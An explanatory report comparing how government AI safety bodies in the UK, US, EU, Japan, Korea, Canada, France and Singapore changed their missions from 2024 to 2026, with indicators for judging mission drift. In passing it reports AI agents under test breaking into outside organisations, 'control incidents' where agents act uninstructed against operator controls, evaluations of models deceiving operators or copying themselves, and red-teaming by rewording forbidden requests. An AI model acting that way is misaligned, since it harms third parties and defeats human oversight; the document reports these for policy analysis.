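# How the missions of government AI safety bodies changed in the EU, Japan, Korea, Canada, France and Singapore, 2024 to 2026

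## What government AI safety bodies are and how they began

A government AI safety body is a public office or institute whose stated task includes assessing or reducing the risks of advanced AI. About ten governments set one up between November 2023 and January 2025. Most of these bodies cannot regulate. They test AI models, write guidance for companies, fund research or bring ministries together, and only the EU's AI Office also enforces a law. In 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States renamed their institutes and moved them toward security and competitiveness (the growth of a country's AI industry or AI use relative to other countries). It was unclear whether the bodies in the EU, Japan, Korea, Canada, France and Singapore were changing in the same way.

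### Models, evaluations and red-teaming

These bodies deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. The most capable models change over time, so a body told to study them will be studying quite different software two years later, even if its instructions stay the same.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government named four things that its new institute would test first:

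- whether a model would help a malicious user, for instance with cybercrime, chemistry, biology or disinformation;
- whether it harms society in ordinary use, through biased outputs, manipulation or loss of privacy;
- whether determined users can get past its safeguards;
- whether it could slip out of human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The government did this work itself for two main reasons. First, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Second, tests related to national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments can provide.

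The same document states that the institute would not declare any system "safe" or decide on releases. Evaluators can underestimate a model because someone else may find a better way to draw out its capabilities, so a test that finds a problem gives a government more information than one that finds none.

Red-teaming is one way to evaluate an AI system. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute, defines it as a method of finding an AI system's vulnerabilities from the attacker's point of view. For example, testers might reword a forbidden request until the model complies.

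### Safety and security

Safety means preventing harm from AI systems in general, including accidents, loss of control and harm to individuals, while security means protecting against hostile actors and threats to the state.

A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to hurt himself is only a safety problem, because nobody attacked the system. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), that is only a security problem, because the model may behave well. A model that gives an amateur instructions for making a chemical weapon is both, because a hostile person asked for an answer that the model's safeguards should have blocked.

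Governments distinguish AI safety from security in different ways. In 2023 the UK government said its AI Safety Institute would cover both, and it listed help with weapons and cybercrime first among the institute's tests. When Japan's Cabinet Office described the institute's later change of name, it used "safety" for the transparency, robustness and reliability of models, and "security" for their use in cyber or chemical attacks. A test for help with chemical weapons is therefore core safety work in the UK government's usage but security work in the Cabinet Office's. So security work at a safety body is not, by itself, a sign that the body has changed.

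Translation also makes the names harder to interpret. In the press release *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the Government of Canada quotes its minister calling the new body the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". The most likely explanation is that the quotation was translated literally from French, which commonly uses *sécurité* for both "safety" and "security". The French name of France's institute also uses *sécurité*, so "security" in its English name is weak evidence about its purpose.

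### The foundings, November 2023 to January 2025

The first two institutes came out of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. On 1 November, according to the law firm Akin Gump (*Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023), the Biden administration announced a US institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that the institute would develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide test environments for researchers.

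The British institute followed on 2 November. It had a head start because it made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Some months later, the institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* reported two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. The American institute took longer to become operational. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which named Elizabeth Kelly as first director, refers to the institute in the future tense in one sentence and the past tense in another. Japan's Cabinet Office dates the American institute to February 2024, which is probably when it started work rather than when it was announced.

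Japan then opened the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024, after Prime Minister Kishida gave the instruction in December 2023. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February, creating the EU's AI Office. The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, the law that the Office was to enforce, but the Commission created the Office early so that preparation could begin.

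The second AI summit, in Seoul, brought a handful of national projects closer to a joint international effort. On 21 May 2024 the EU and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They declared a shared ambition to build an international network, and mentioned sharing information about models, creating evaluations jointly and monitoring safety incidents as possible steps. They did not agree on a common form for member institutions, and the statement covers any public or government-backed institution that facilitates safety research, testing or guidance.

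On 22 May 2024, Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI Safety Institute, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Canada announced its institute on 12 November 2024. Korea opened the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 27 November, according to The Korea Times (2024). France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) came last. A minister inaugurated it on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory and a member of INESIA.

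By then the planned network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), had launched with ten members in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Korea joined six days before its own institute opened, and France joined ten weeks before INESIA opened. Germany and Italy were not members, although they had backed the Seoul text. Kenya was a member without having backed it. Membership shows that a government wanted to take part in the network, but it is weak evidence of what that government had built at home.

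### Four kinds of body

The bodies fall into at least four kinds, and some belong to more than one. They are less alike than the UK government suggested when it announced the Seoul agreement and described the institutions that the network would bring together as "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute".

**In-house evaluators** employ technical staff who test models themselves. The British and American institutes are the clear examples. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the British institute had more than 200 people as of September 2025 and an initial budget of £100 million, while the American one had about 30 people and $10 million, based on 2024 figures. Neither began with power over the companies whose models it tests. The British government made information-sharing with companies voluntary, and the American institute tested unreleased models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic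 and other developers.

The EU AI Office is a **regulator** within a department of the European Commission, not a separate agency. It mainly deals with what EU law calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Models with "systemic risk" are subject to extra safety duties. The Office investigates possible breaches of the rules on these models, collects complaints, runs evaluations and helps to prepare the Commission's decisions. Its founding text also gives it the job of speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI that contributes to "the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union". That text dates from January 2024, so talk of competitiveness in later AI Office documents is not new.

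**Coordinating secretariats** have a small core and rely on other organisations for most of the work. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) brings together 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations, with its secretariat inside the IPA, a government-affiliated information technology agency. It lists its roles as supporting the government, acting as a hub for AI safety in Japan and helping to build international consensus. Japan's Cabinet Office said in April 2026 that the institute had lacked the staff and money to build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations, and had used work by national research institutes and, more recently, outside contractors.

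INESIA has even less formal structure. Inria, the French computer science institute, notes in *On the importance of a national AI strategy* that INESIA has no legal personality. It links four existing bodies: Inria, LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation. A security office, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, and an economic office, the Directorate General for Enterprise, have led it jointly from the start.

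Canada's institute mainly funds research. The Government of Canada gave it C$50 million over five years and divided its research into two streams. CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists across institutions, runs the stream in which experts propose the questions. The National Research Council carries out the other, on projects that the government chooses, and which reflect government priorities such as cybersecurity. CIFAR put its own share at C$27 million, equal to just over half of the institute's initial budget.

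The institutes in Singapore and Korea are partly evaluators and partly research centres. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says in *About Us* that it will drive the country's evaluation and testing work. It does this work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The Korea Times reported that the Korean science ministry expected Korea AISI to lead national research on risks such as abuse and loss of control.

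### The Japanese typology, and why names mislead

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts the field differently. In its draft of 7 April 2026 it distinguishes three types of national strategy and proposes that Japan take the best of each:

| Type | How the Cabinet Office describes it |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom and United States | The government builds its own capacity to evaluate models and so secures a technical lead |
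| EU (France) | The AI Act and market rules do the work, through enforcement |
| Singapore, Canada and Korea | Open-source tools and the research community lead the way to practical use, with guidance that companies can apply |

Japan's own model would combine them. Government and industry would write safety benchmarks together, and companies could assess themselves against those benchmarks. The government would keep enough expertise to evaluate models and help draft any rules it needed.

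The scheme is a useful record of how one government saw the others, but it is less reliable as a description of the bodies. The Cabinet Office was arguing for a larger J-AISI, and three neat foreign models with a Japanese synthesis suit that purpose. The scheme also sorts countries by their overall strategy, which can differ from what their safety bodies do. France is the clearest example. It is grouped with the regulator because it applies the AI Act as an EU member, but none of the three missions LNE lists for INESIA is enforcement. They are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, to secure advanced models and to support regulation.

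The bodies' names are a less reliable guide to what they do than the typology. The EU AI Office has more power over the safety of models than any of the others, although "safety" is not in its name, while the Canadian institute has the word in its name but cannot oblige a company to do anything. Both work on evaluations, but the results are used differently. An evaluation by the AI Office can contribute to a Commission decision against a company, while one that CIFAR pays for will normally end as a research paper.

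The two would also change in different ways. If the EU postponed a duty in the AI Act, companies would have more time to comply and the AI Office would have less to enforce, even if its stated mission stayed the same. If Canada shifted its grants from loss of control to cybersecurity, different projects would get funding, but companies' duties would not change. A comparison therefore has to cover the AI Office's enforcement powers and deadlines as well as the projects Canada funds.

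### Events of 2026 that several governments faced

Two developments in 2026 drew reactions from several of these governments:

- **April 2026:** the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a new frontier model.
- **From July 2026:** AI agents under test, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, broke into outside organisations. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in mid-July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests.

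The break-ins involved both safety and security. They were accidents in that no hostile actor sent the agents, but the affected organisations still faced a cyberattack. A government that gives its safety body more cybersecurity work as a result may be responding to a safety failure.

Worry about AI and cyberattacks predates both Mythos Preview and the July break-ins. The draft from Japan's Cabinet Office cites a threat briefing that Anthropic published in November 2025, on attacks in which the company's Claude model did most of the work and humans only 10 to 20 per cent. Neither development can explain why the Japanese prime minister ordered a stronger J-AISI, with AI security as a stated aim, in December 2025.

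## How to tell whether a body's mission has changed

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's actual work away from its founding purpose. The term is most common in research on social enterprises, businesses that try to solve a social problem. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, gives the example of microfinance organisations, which exist to make small loans to poor people. Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus accused several of them of drifting toward profit. Other researchers argued that these lenders drift by making larger loans, which go to wealthier clients. A lender can do this for years without changing its name or mission statement.

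Researchers disagree on whether mission drift is a change in an organisation's work or in how outsiders see it. Grimes and colleagues define it as a perceived mismatch between what an organisation does and what people think it stands for. *Micro Foundations of Mission Drift* (Okafor and Séllei, 2026) describes it as a gradual shift from the intended founding purpose. A definition based on the work suits AI safety bodies better, because many outsiders know these bodies only through their names and ministers' speeches. Their impressions could change while the staff went on running the same tests.

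Drift can be deliberate, as when a minister orders it, or accidental, as when evaluators gradually leave and nobody replaces them. It is not always bad. Grimes and colleagues point out that organisations sometimes have to depart from past practice to keep up with their surroundings. A safety body that moves from testing chatbots to testing AI agents has adapted, because it is still trying to find out what harm the most capable models could do. Moving from testing models to helping companies sell them would be drift, even if the country benefited.

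### Four changes that look like drift

Governments sometimes rename a body without changing its work. Their reasons may be political or diplomatic, and the new name may describe the existing work better than the old one.

A shorter list of risks is harder to interpret. The British institute originally planned to test for harms such as bias. In February 2025, according to eWeek, the government said that the institute would not focus on bias. But *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that by May 2024 the institute's evaluations had covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and attempts to get past safeguards, with no separate item for bias. Dropping bias from the stated aims therefore probably changed the evaluations less than the announcement suggested.

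Governments may also ask a safety body to promote industry. If a body with 20 evaluators hires five people to help companies use its tests, it still has 20 evaluators. The new task becomes drift when it takes staff, money or management time from the old one.

Finally, a body can grow or shrink without changing its mission. A severe cut can still end its useful work, because a body left with two evaluators may be unable to test a frontier model properly. But that is a loss of capacity, and the remedy is more funding.

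### What earlier studies measured

To tell whether a mission has changed, we need a description of where it started, and Araujo and colleagues provide the most useful early one. They described the "first wave" of institutes as technical government institutions with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They also identified three functions (research, standards and cooperation), with evaluations central to all three.

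Only the British, American and Japanese institutes fitted the first wave. Araujo and colleagues treated the EU AI Office separately because it regulates, and they had too little information to analyse the bodies in Canada, France and Singapore in depth, so their classification is a good baseline for Japan but a weak one for those three countries. It also sorts work by type rather than by subject, so a body could move all its researchers from studying loss of control to studying factory robots and still count as a research institute.

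*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what the bodies did in three joint testing exercises by the international network of institutes, published between November 2024 and July 2025. For each of the network's ten members, it records separately whether the member helped design the tests and whether it ran the models.

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. France, Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations of them in the exercise on AI agents. Canada has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises, but it translated and annotated material, wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and contributed to the cybersecurity work. So a credit in a joint report is not evidence that a body tests models itself. If Canada runs no models in a later exercise either, that will not be a decline. It is also unclear from the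 published documents whether Canada chose this role.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated the British institute on six dimensions, including accountability and resilience. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but published the criteria and the evidence behind each rating so that others can dispute particular claims. A judgement about mission drift also needs published criteria and evidence.

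### Eight indicators

The table sets out eight things to check. No single one settles the matter.

| Indicator | What to observe, and where | What would count as a change | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The official name in the original language; announcements and the body's website | A new name together with a new or abandoned task | A new name or translation for the same work |
| Legal or founding text | Purposes and tasks in the law, decision or ministerial instruction; official gazettes and ministry websites | An amendment that adds or removes a task | A tidied-up text with the same tasks |
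| List of risks covered | Risks in mission statements, work plans and calls for research | A risk disappears from the list and from later work | A shorter summary, or the removal of a risk that the body never worked on |
| Published outputs by subject | Reports, guides and test results, sorted by risk; publication pages and annual reports | The share on the founding risks falls and stays down | One unusual year, or a shift across the whole research field |
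| Staff and budget by function | Posts and money for evaluation, research, coordination and industry support; budgets, annual reports and job advertisements | Posts or money move from safety work to another function | Even cuts or growth, or a new way of counting |
| Legal powers and access to models | What the body can demand, and which models it tests before release; laws, agreements and companies' reports on their models | The body gains or loses a power, or its early access ends | One company withholds one model |
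| Reporting line and partner ministries | Who appoints the head, approves the work plan and pays; decrees and organisation charts | A ministry with different aims takes control and changes the work plan | A reshuffle that only renames the ministry |
| Treatment of unwelcome findings | Whether the body publishes results that embarrass a company or the government; reports, parliamentary questions and the press | The body stops publishing a kind of result that it used to publish | Silence because the tests found nothing or the results are secret |

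**Names** are the easiest indicator to check and probably the weakest. When the British institute changed its name in 2025, the minister responsible told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The OECD described the institute's mandate as broader, while Rost described it as narrower.

The meanings of the terms also change. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) defines AI security broadly enough to include containing and controlling potentially malicious AI agents, which many people would call safety work. The Chinese word *anquan* poses the same translation problem as the French *sécurité*. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that *anquan* covers both safety and security.

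**Founding texts** are stronger evidence when they are laws, because a government has to amend a law in public. The British institute has no founding law. A minister created it by decision, as Rost notes, and a minister can redirect it the same way. For a body like this, an unchanged founding document is weak evidence that the mission is the same.

**Published outputs** are the most direct evidence of what a body does, but someone has to sort them by subject. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) groups the institute's main work into four types of activity: evaluation methods and guides, regulation and standards, international cooperation, and deployment in industry and society. A reader would have to go through the individual guides and projects to find out how much of the work concerns cyberattacks or loss of control.

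It also helps to compare a body's research with the rest of its field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted AI safety papers by subject and found that the share on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9 per cent in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the combined share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 to 60 per cent. An institute that published more on attacks and defences in those years may only have followed other researchers. A shift against the field's trend, or one much larger than it, would be better evidence that the institute's mission had changed.

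**Staff and budget figures** are useful because people and money limit what a body can do, but different sources count different things. Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it at £66 million a year. Someone who ignored the periods would report a cut of a third, although the second figure is far more money per year. Staff counts also vary in what they cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives "over 100 technical staff" and the Japanese Cabinet Office gives more than 200 people, but these are compatible because the larger number can include lawyers, managers and policy staff.

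**Access to models** partly depends on companies. Rost gave the British institute a failing grade for its ability to correct or halt AI systems, because it cannot compel a company to share a model or delay a release. If a company withdrew its cooperation, the institute would test fewer models, but its mission would be the same. If the institute stopped asking for access, that would be better evidence that its mission had changed. Legal powers matter much more for a regulator such as the EU AI Office.

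**The reporting line** has to be compared with the founding arrangements. Araujo and colleagues list the American institute under the Department of Commerce and the Japanese one under the economy ministry, through the agency that hosts it, so it is normal for a safety body to report to an economic ministry. A move from a security office to an economic one, or the reverse, deserves attention, but it is only an administrative change unless it affects the work plan.

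Whether a body publishes **unwelcome findings** is the most revealing indicator and the hardest to observe. A body can keep its staff, budget and list of risks and still become useless to the public if it only publishes good news. Araujo and colleagues explain that institutes need good relations with companies to get early access, and that critics worry this closeness makes institutes less willing to hold those companies accountable.

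Public reporting on government-led assessments is uncommon and limited, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Rost writes that nobody is required to tell the British Parliament when a company refuses early access. Outsiders therefore usually cannot distinguish a suppressed finding from a test that found nothing. They would have firmer evidence if a body that used to name models and their failures stopped doing so.

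A judgement that a body's mission has drifted should rest on its outputs, staff or budget, and for a regulator also on its powers and how it uses them. The other indicators can support that judgement or help explain it. A new name, a shorter list of risks and a different ministry may all result from one political decision, so they should not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

### Two invented bodies

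Suppose body A, a safety institute, publishes 20 reports in 2024, of which 14 deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and six with bias. In 2025 the government replaces "safety" with "security" in body A's name. In 2026 body A again publishes 20 reports, 14 on the same three subjects and six on the theft of model weights.

Body A still devotes 70 per cent of its reports to the same risks, although someone judging by its name alone would think it had given up safety. But it has stopped working on bias. If its founding text made bias a core task, this is a real but partial change in its mission, and one would have to read the reports to find it.

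Body B keeps the word "safety" in its name. In 2024 it has 30 staff, including 20 evaluators and five people who support industry. By 2026 it has eight evaluators. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | Evaluators | Industry support | Other staff | Total | Evaluators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 67% |
| 2026, after posts moved to industry support | 8 | 17 | 5 | 30 | 27% |
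| 2026, after even cuts | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 67% |

If the posts moved to industry support, body B's mission has changed, though neither its name nor its total headcount shows it. Its publications might also look normal for another year, because staff would still be finishing reports on tests the team ran before it shrank. If the government cut all the teams evenly, body B is much weaker but has the same priorities.

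The number of evaluators falls from 20 to eight in both cases, so the figure means little without the rest of the staff list. Body B might also have moved the 12 evaluators to a national laboratory that now runs the same tests on its behalf, in which case it would have reorganised without changing its mission.

### Dual aims, national policy and short records

Some bodies aimed to promote AI from the start, so a new guide for companies from one of them is weak evidence that its mission has changed. The EU AI Office is one example. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* noted in 2024 that Singapore's centre also had to balance safety against innovation and AI adoption. Araujo and colleagues found that the Japanese institute's early goals included strengthening the local business environment.

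The balance between the two aims can still shift. A body that spent half its budget on safety work in its first year and a tenth in its third would have largely abandoned one of its founding purposes. Detecting this requires a figure for the first year, but few of these bodies published a budget breakdown that early. Without one, it may be impossible to tell whether the balance has shifted.

Government policy is separate from a body's mandate. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. This is a reasonable way to study countries, but a government could improve its position by passing a law on incident reporting while halving the staff of its safety institute.

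France shows how easily a government's priorities can be mistaken for its institute's mission. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues observed that the French government put innovation ahead of safety in its preparations for the Paris summit, and suggested that France might start a second wave of institutes more focused on innovation. That was a reasonable guess given the information they had, but when INESIA opened a few months later, none of its three missions was to promote innovation.

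The last difficulty is that the bodies outside Britain and America will have existed for only 23 to 35 months by the end of 2026. Annual reports give two or three data points for each body, and the first often describes one that was still hiring. Some budgets are even less informative. Canada's initial budget covers five years, so the total could stay the same until the next funding decision even if the institute changed its priorities completely.

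A short record is even harder to interpret when a body publishes few reports a year. Suppose that each of body A's reports has a 70 per cent chance of dealing with its founding risks. In a year with 20 reports, the number on those risks would fall between 10 and 18 more than 95 per cent of the time, so a drop from 16 to 12 could easily be chance. *Whose Safety?* treats shares for the whole field as unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and a small institute may publish far fewer than that.

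Recent changes are the hardest to judge. If a government set up a cybersecurity team in its safety body after the break-ins of July 2026, that team will have worked for less than six months by the end of the year, so it could be either the start of a new mission or a temporary response to an emergency.

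## The United Kingdom and the United States as the standard of comparison

The United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. On 3 June the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Both governments dropped the word "safety", but only the American one told its institute to promote national industry. Each body has worked under its new mission for about a year and a half or longer, so we can compare the announcements with what the staff did afterwards.

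### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

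The government gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry). One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's research laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

The same press release ruled out any focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute's 2023 list of things to test had included bias but not freedom of speech, so it is odd that the government mentioned freedom of speech. It may have been responding to American politics. US Vice President JD Vance had just warned the Paris summit against too much caution about AI, and Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle "struck a very similar note", though similar language is weak evidence of the British government's motives.

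Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and an abandoned subject. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start, and its early evaluations largely support this.

Loss of control stayed in the remit, although the press release did not mention it. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle warned in a written statement to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He called the institute critical to dealing with these risks (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

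Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", but he gave the institute no commercial tasks. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day, and a separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, was responsible for it.

### The American renaming

An earlier plan might have changed the American body less. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned name kept the word "Safety". According to one of its sources, an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before.

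In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was strange because the US AI Safety Institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

Half of the six tasks in the statement were ordinary work for a safety body. US CAISI would write guidelines and help industry to develop voluntary standards, test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and work on evaluations with other federal agencies. The other three were about foreign competition:

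- to assess American and rival AI systems, the use of foreign AI, and the state of international competition;
- to look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in the AI systems of adversaries;
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

US CAISI would also be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name.

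On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. US CAISI was then renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the new name is not evidence of a change in mission.

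### The mission texts compared

The table compares each institute's founding aims with the texts of February and June 2025.

| Subject | Founding aims, 2023 | Texts of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK: hostile use | Test whether models help with cybercrime, chemistry, biology or disinformation | Study weapons and cyberattacks, and also fraud and child sexual abuse |
| UK: harm in ordinary use | Test for bias, manipulation and loss of privacy | No focus on bias; no mention of manipulation or privacy |
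| UK: safeguards | Test whether determined users can get past them | No mention |
| UK: loss of control | Test whether models deceive their operators or copy themselves | Consider risks "from the models themselves" |
| UK: promoting industry | No such task | No such task, though the government hoped for more public confidence in AI |
| US: standards | Standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content | Guidelines on security and voluntary standards; no mention of authenticating content |
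| US: testing | Test environments for researchers | Evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| US: foreign AI | No such task | Assess adversaries' systems and the use of foreign AI |
| US: promoting industry | No such task | Be industry's main contact, oppose foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards |

The 2025 British text is a press release, which is usually shorter than a founding paper, so its omission of manipulation, privacy and safeguards is little evidence of a changed mission. Its explicit exclusion of bias is stronger evidence. In the American case the additions matter most, because opposing other countries' regulations was not part of the 2023 aims.

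The phrase "demonstrable risks" could also narrow a centre's work. A test can show today that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would escape human control. A centre that took the phrase literally could therefore neglect the risk of losing control until an accident happened.

### The British institute's work after the renaming

The British institute grew from about two dozen researchers in early 2024, by its own count, to more than 100 technical staff. The later figure comes from the 2025 to 2026 annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also counted more than 30 advanced models tested. The institute also had access agreements with the major developers. DSIT still used the word "safety", describing the institute's field as "AI safety and security research".

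DSIT's research plans give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a cut of 9 per cent before inflation. But in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute receives all of it by 2029/30, its planned funding for those four years will rise by half, from £240 million to £360 million.

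The government justified the October package mainly by citing the threat of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Money for industry was again separate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists support for chip design and British AI companies alongside the security spending, but assigns neither to the institute.

These totals do not show how the AI Security Institute divides its money between crime, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its research gives a better idea. The institute reports more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions, in addition to its own studies. It also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

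In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This security research also matters for safety in general, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it.

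The institute also published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. So at least some work on manipulation continued, although the 2025 press release had left it out.

The clearest evidence about loss of control is a letter that the institute's directors sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. The institute published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its main warnings. The directors believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought that AI systems able to improve themselves without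 human involvement had become much closer in recent months.

None of this depends on a hostile state or a criminal, so an institute that had given up safety for security would be unlikely to write to the prime minister about it.

The letter is weaker evidence of independence. Burnham asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and he used it to argue for an international agreement on human control of AI. The finding was unwelcome to AI companies but useful to the prime minister, so a report that embarrassed him would be a better test of the institute's independence.

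### US CAISI's work after the renaming

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts US CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Japan's Cabinet Office gave the same figure for US CAISI in 2024, before Lutnick added the new tasks. Unless other agencies lent the center staff, each new task must have taken time from the old ones, though no published breakdown shows how much.

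It also lost two directors. The administration hired the first in April 2026 and fired him within days. The second resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

Congress could give US CAISI more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law. In late November House Republicans still hoped that before the new Congress meets in January 2027 they could pass a bill he co-wrote. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that this bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current funding.

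Despite its small budget, US CAISI did a fair amount of technical work. NIST lists guidance on the statistics of model evaluations, a project on AI agents, a joint exercise with the British institute, and agreements with the non-profit OpenMined and the agency that handles federal purchasing. Some of the commercial language may affect only how the work is presented. NIST says that one of its consortia will focus on "AI innovation and adoption", but the consortium's six task groups deal with measurement and evaluation.

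The models that NIST names are better evidence of US CAISI's purpose. US CAISI assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and later GLM-5.2. The British institute tested both models too, so testing Chinese models does not by itself show a change of purpose. Measuring how far Chinese models lag behind American ones is useful both to people who worry about dangerous capabilities spreading and to people who want to win a race. But Lutnick had explicitly told US CAISI to assess the international competition, and the British institute had no such instruction.

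The best evidence that safety work survived is NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the centre wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. It contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, such as monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down and notifying the government. The practices address "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. The definition excludes actions directed by an adversary, so the guidance is about accidents and loss of control, although its cover is labelled "Joint Cybersecurity Information".

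AP reports, however, that the centre suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. AP's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad, since the guidance on control incidents came out in October. But the test reports were how outsiders could see the centre's findings about a named model.

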